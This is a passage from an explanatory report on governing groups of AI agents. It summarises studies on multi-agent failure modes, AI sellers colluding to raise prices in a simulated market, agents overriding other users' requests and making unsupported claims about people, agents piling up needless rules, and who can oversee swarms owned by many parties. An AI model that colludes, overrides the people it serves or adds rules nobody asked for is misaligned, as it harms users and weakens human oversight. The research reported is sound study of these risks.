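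When an agent hires people, someone must also be responsible for how it treats them. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics, where software already assigns tasks and measures performance, and a growing body of research links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. If the plastics agent paid a stranger to collect soil samples beside a busy road, the record would need to show who approved the payment and who was responsible for that person's safety.

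Official guidance has begun to treat groups of agents as a separate subject. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) sorts deployments into governance tiers. For the tier in which agents are under a single governing body, it covers failures in how agents interact and in governance practices. Who governs the agents matters for responsibility because a company that controls every agent can require complete records and shut down the whole group, while the plastics researcher can do neither with the image service.

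### Rules for groups

A group can fail even if every agent has suitable tools, narrow permissions and a responsible owner. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to bad outcomes for the group, and that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Developers' published tests mostly examine agents one at a time. Anderson found only two exceptions in the system cards that companies release with their models: some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and a benchmark called Vending Bench Arena.

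Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026), published on 9 December, turns to research on how people govern themselves. It examines five ways in which agents with a shared goal can produce a bad result while each behaves sensibly. Anthropic has seen four of the five in its own systems, in which teams range from a few agents to thousands. In the plastics example, they might look like this:

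- Tragedy of the commons: every sub-agent calls the same graph-reading service as often as it likes, and together they exhaust the day's allowance.
- Rule proliferation: each mistake leads to another rule for the shared folder, until following the rules takes longer than reading the graphs.
- Coordination failure: two sub-agents read the same paper and nobody reads another.
- Information cascade: one sub-agent labels an axis linear, and the others copy the label despite evidence in their own papers.
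- Free riding: every sub-agent relies on the others to check the graph reader, so nobody does.

Anthropic recreated such failures under controlled conditions and tested changes to the agents' rules, procedures and incentives. It is optimistic that these changes can help with some of the problems, at least in the short run, and sees the experiments as an early hint of which human remedies also work for agents. In other experiments, some remedies helped much less than others.

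*Institutional AI* (2026) compares written rules with enforced ones in a simulated market where AI sellers decide how much to produce. The sellers can collude by jointly limiting output to raise the price. A written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. When the system enforced public rules, severe collusion fell from 45 of 90 runs to 5 of 90.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares several mechanisms that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents. Contracts and third-party mediation worked best, while reputation was less effective. The foundation treats this ranking as a starting point for further tests, but the result is still a reason for caution about marketplaces such as the Talent Market, where buyers choose agents partly by their ratings.

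The right remedy also depends on the task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated settings in which several users' agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

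A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped more, and it rescued more of the failed orders than running them again. Leaders are not a general solution, however. Appointing a chief executive, for example, did little for Anthropic's game-building swarms.

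These results suggest, though they don't prove, that written instructions help mainly when agents don't know what the group needs, which stated priorities can tell them. The sellers in the simulated market had a reason to collude whatever the written rules were, and changing their behaviour took enforcement. But enforcement can also slow work down. A rule that makes every agent read its messages first delays even the orders that would have gone well without it.

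All these remedies depend on somebody having the power to set the rules. Anthropic can change how its own agents work together, but nobody has that power over agents that belong to many different owners. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in financial and other markets. Baronchelli also asks whether a person harmed by many agents together could reach someone with the authority to put it right. The plastics researcher could complain to the company whose agent accepted the manuscript, but that company might have no power to make the image service take the page down.
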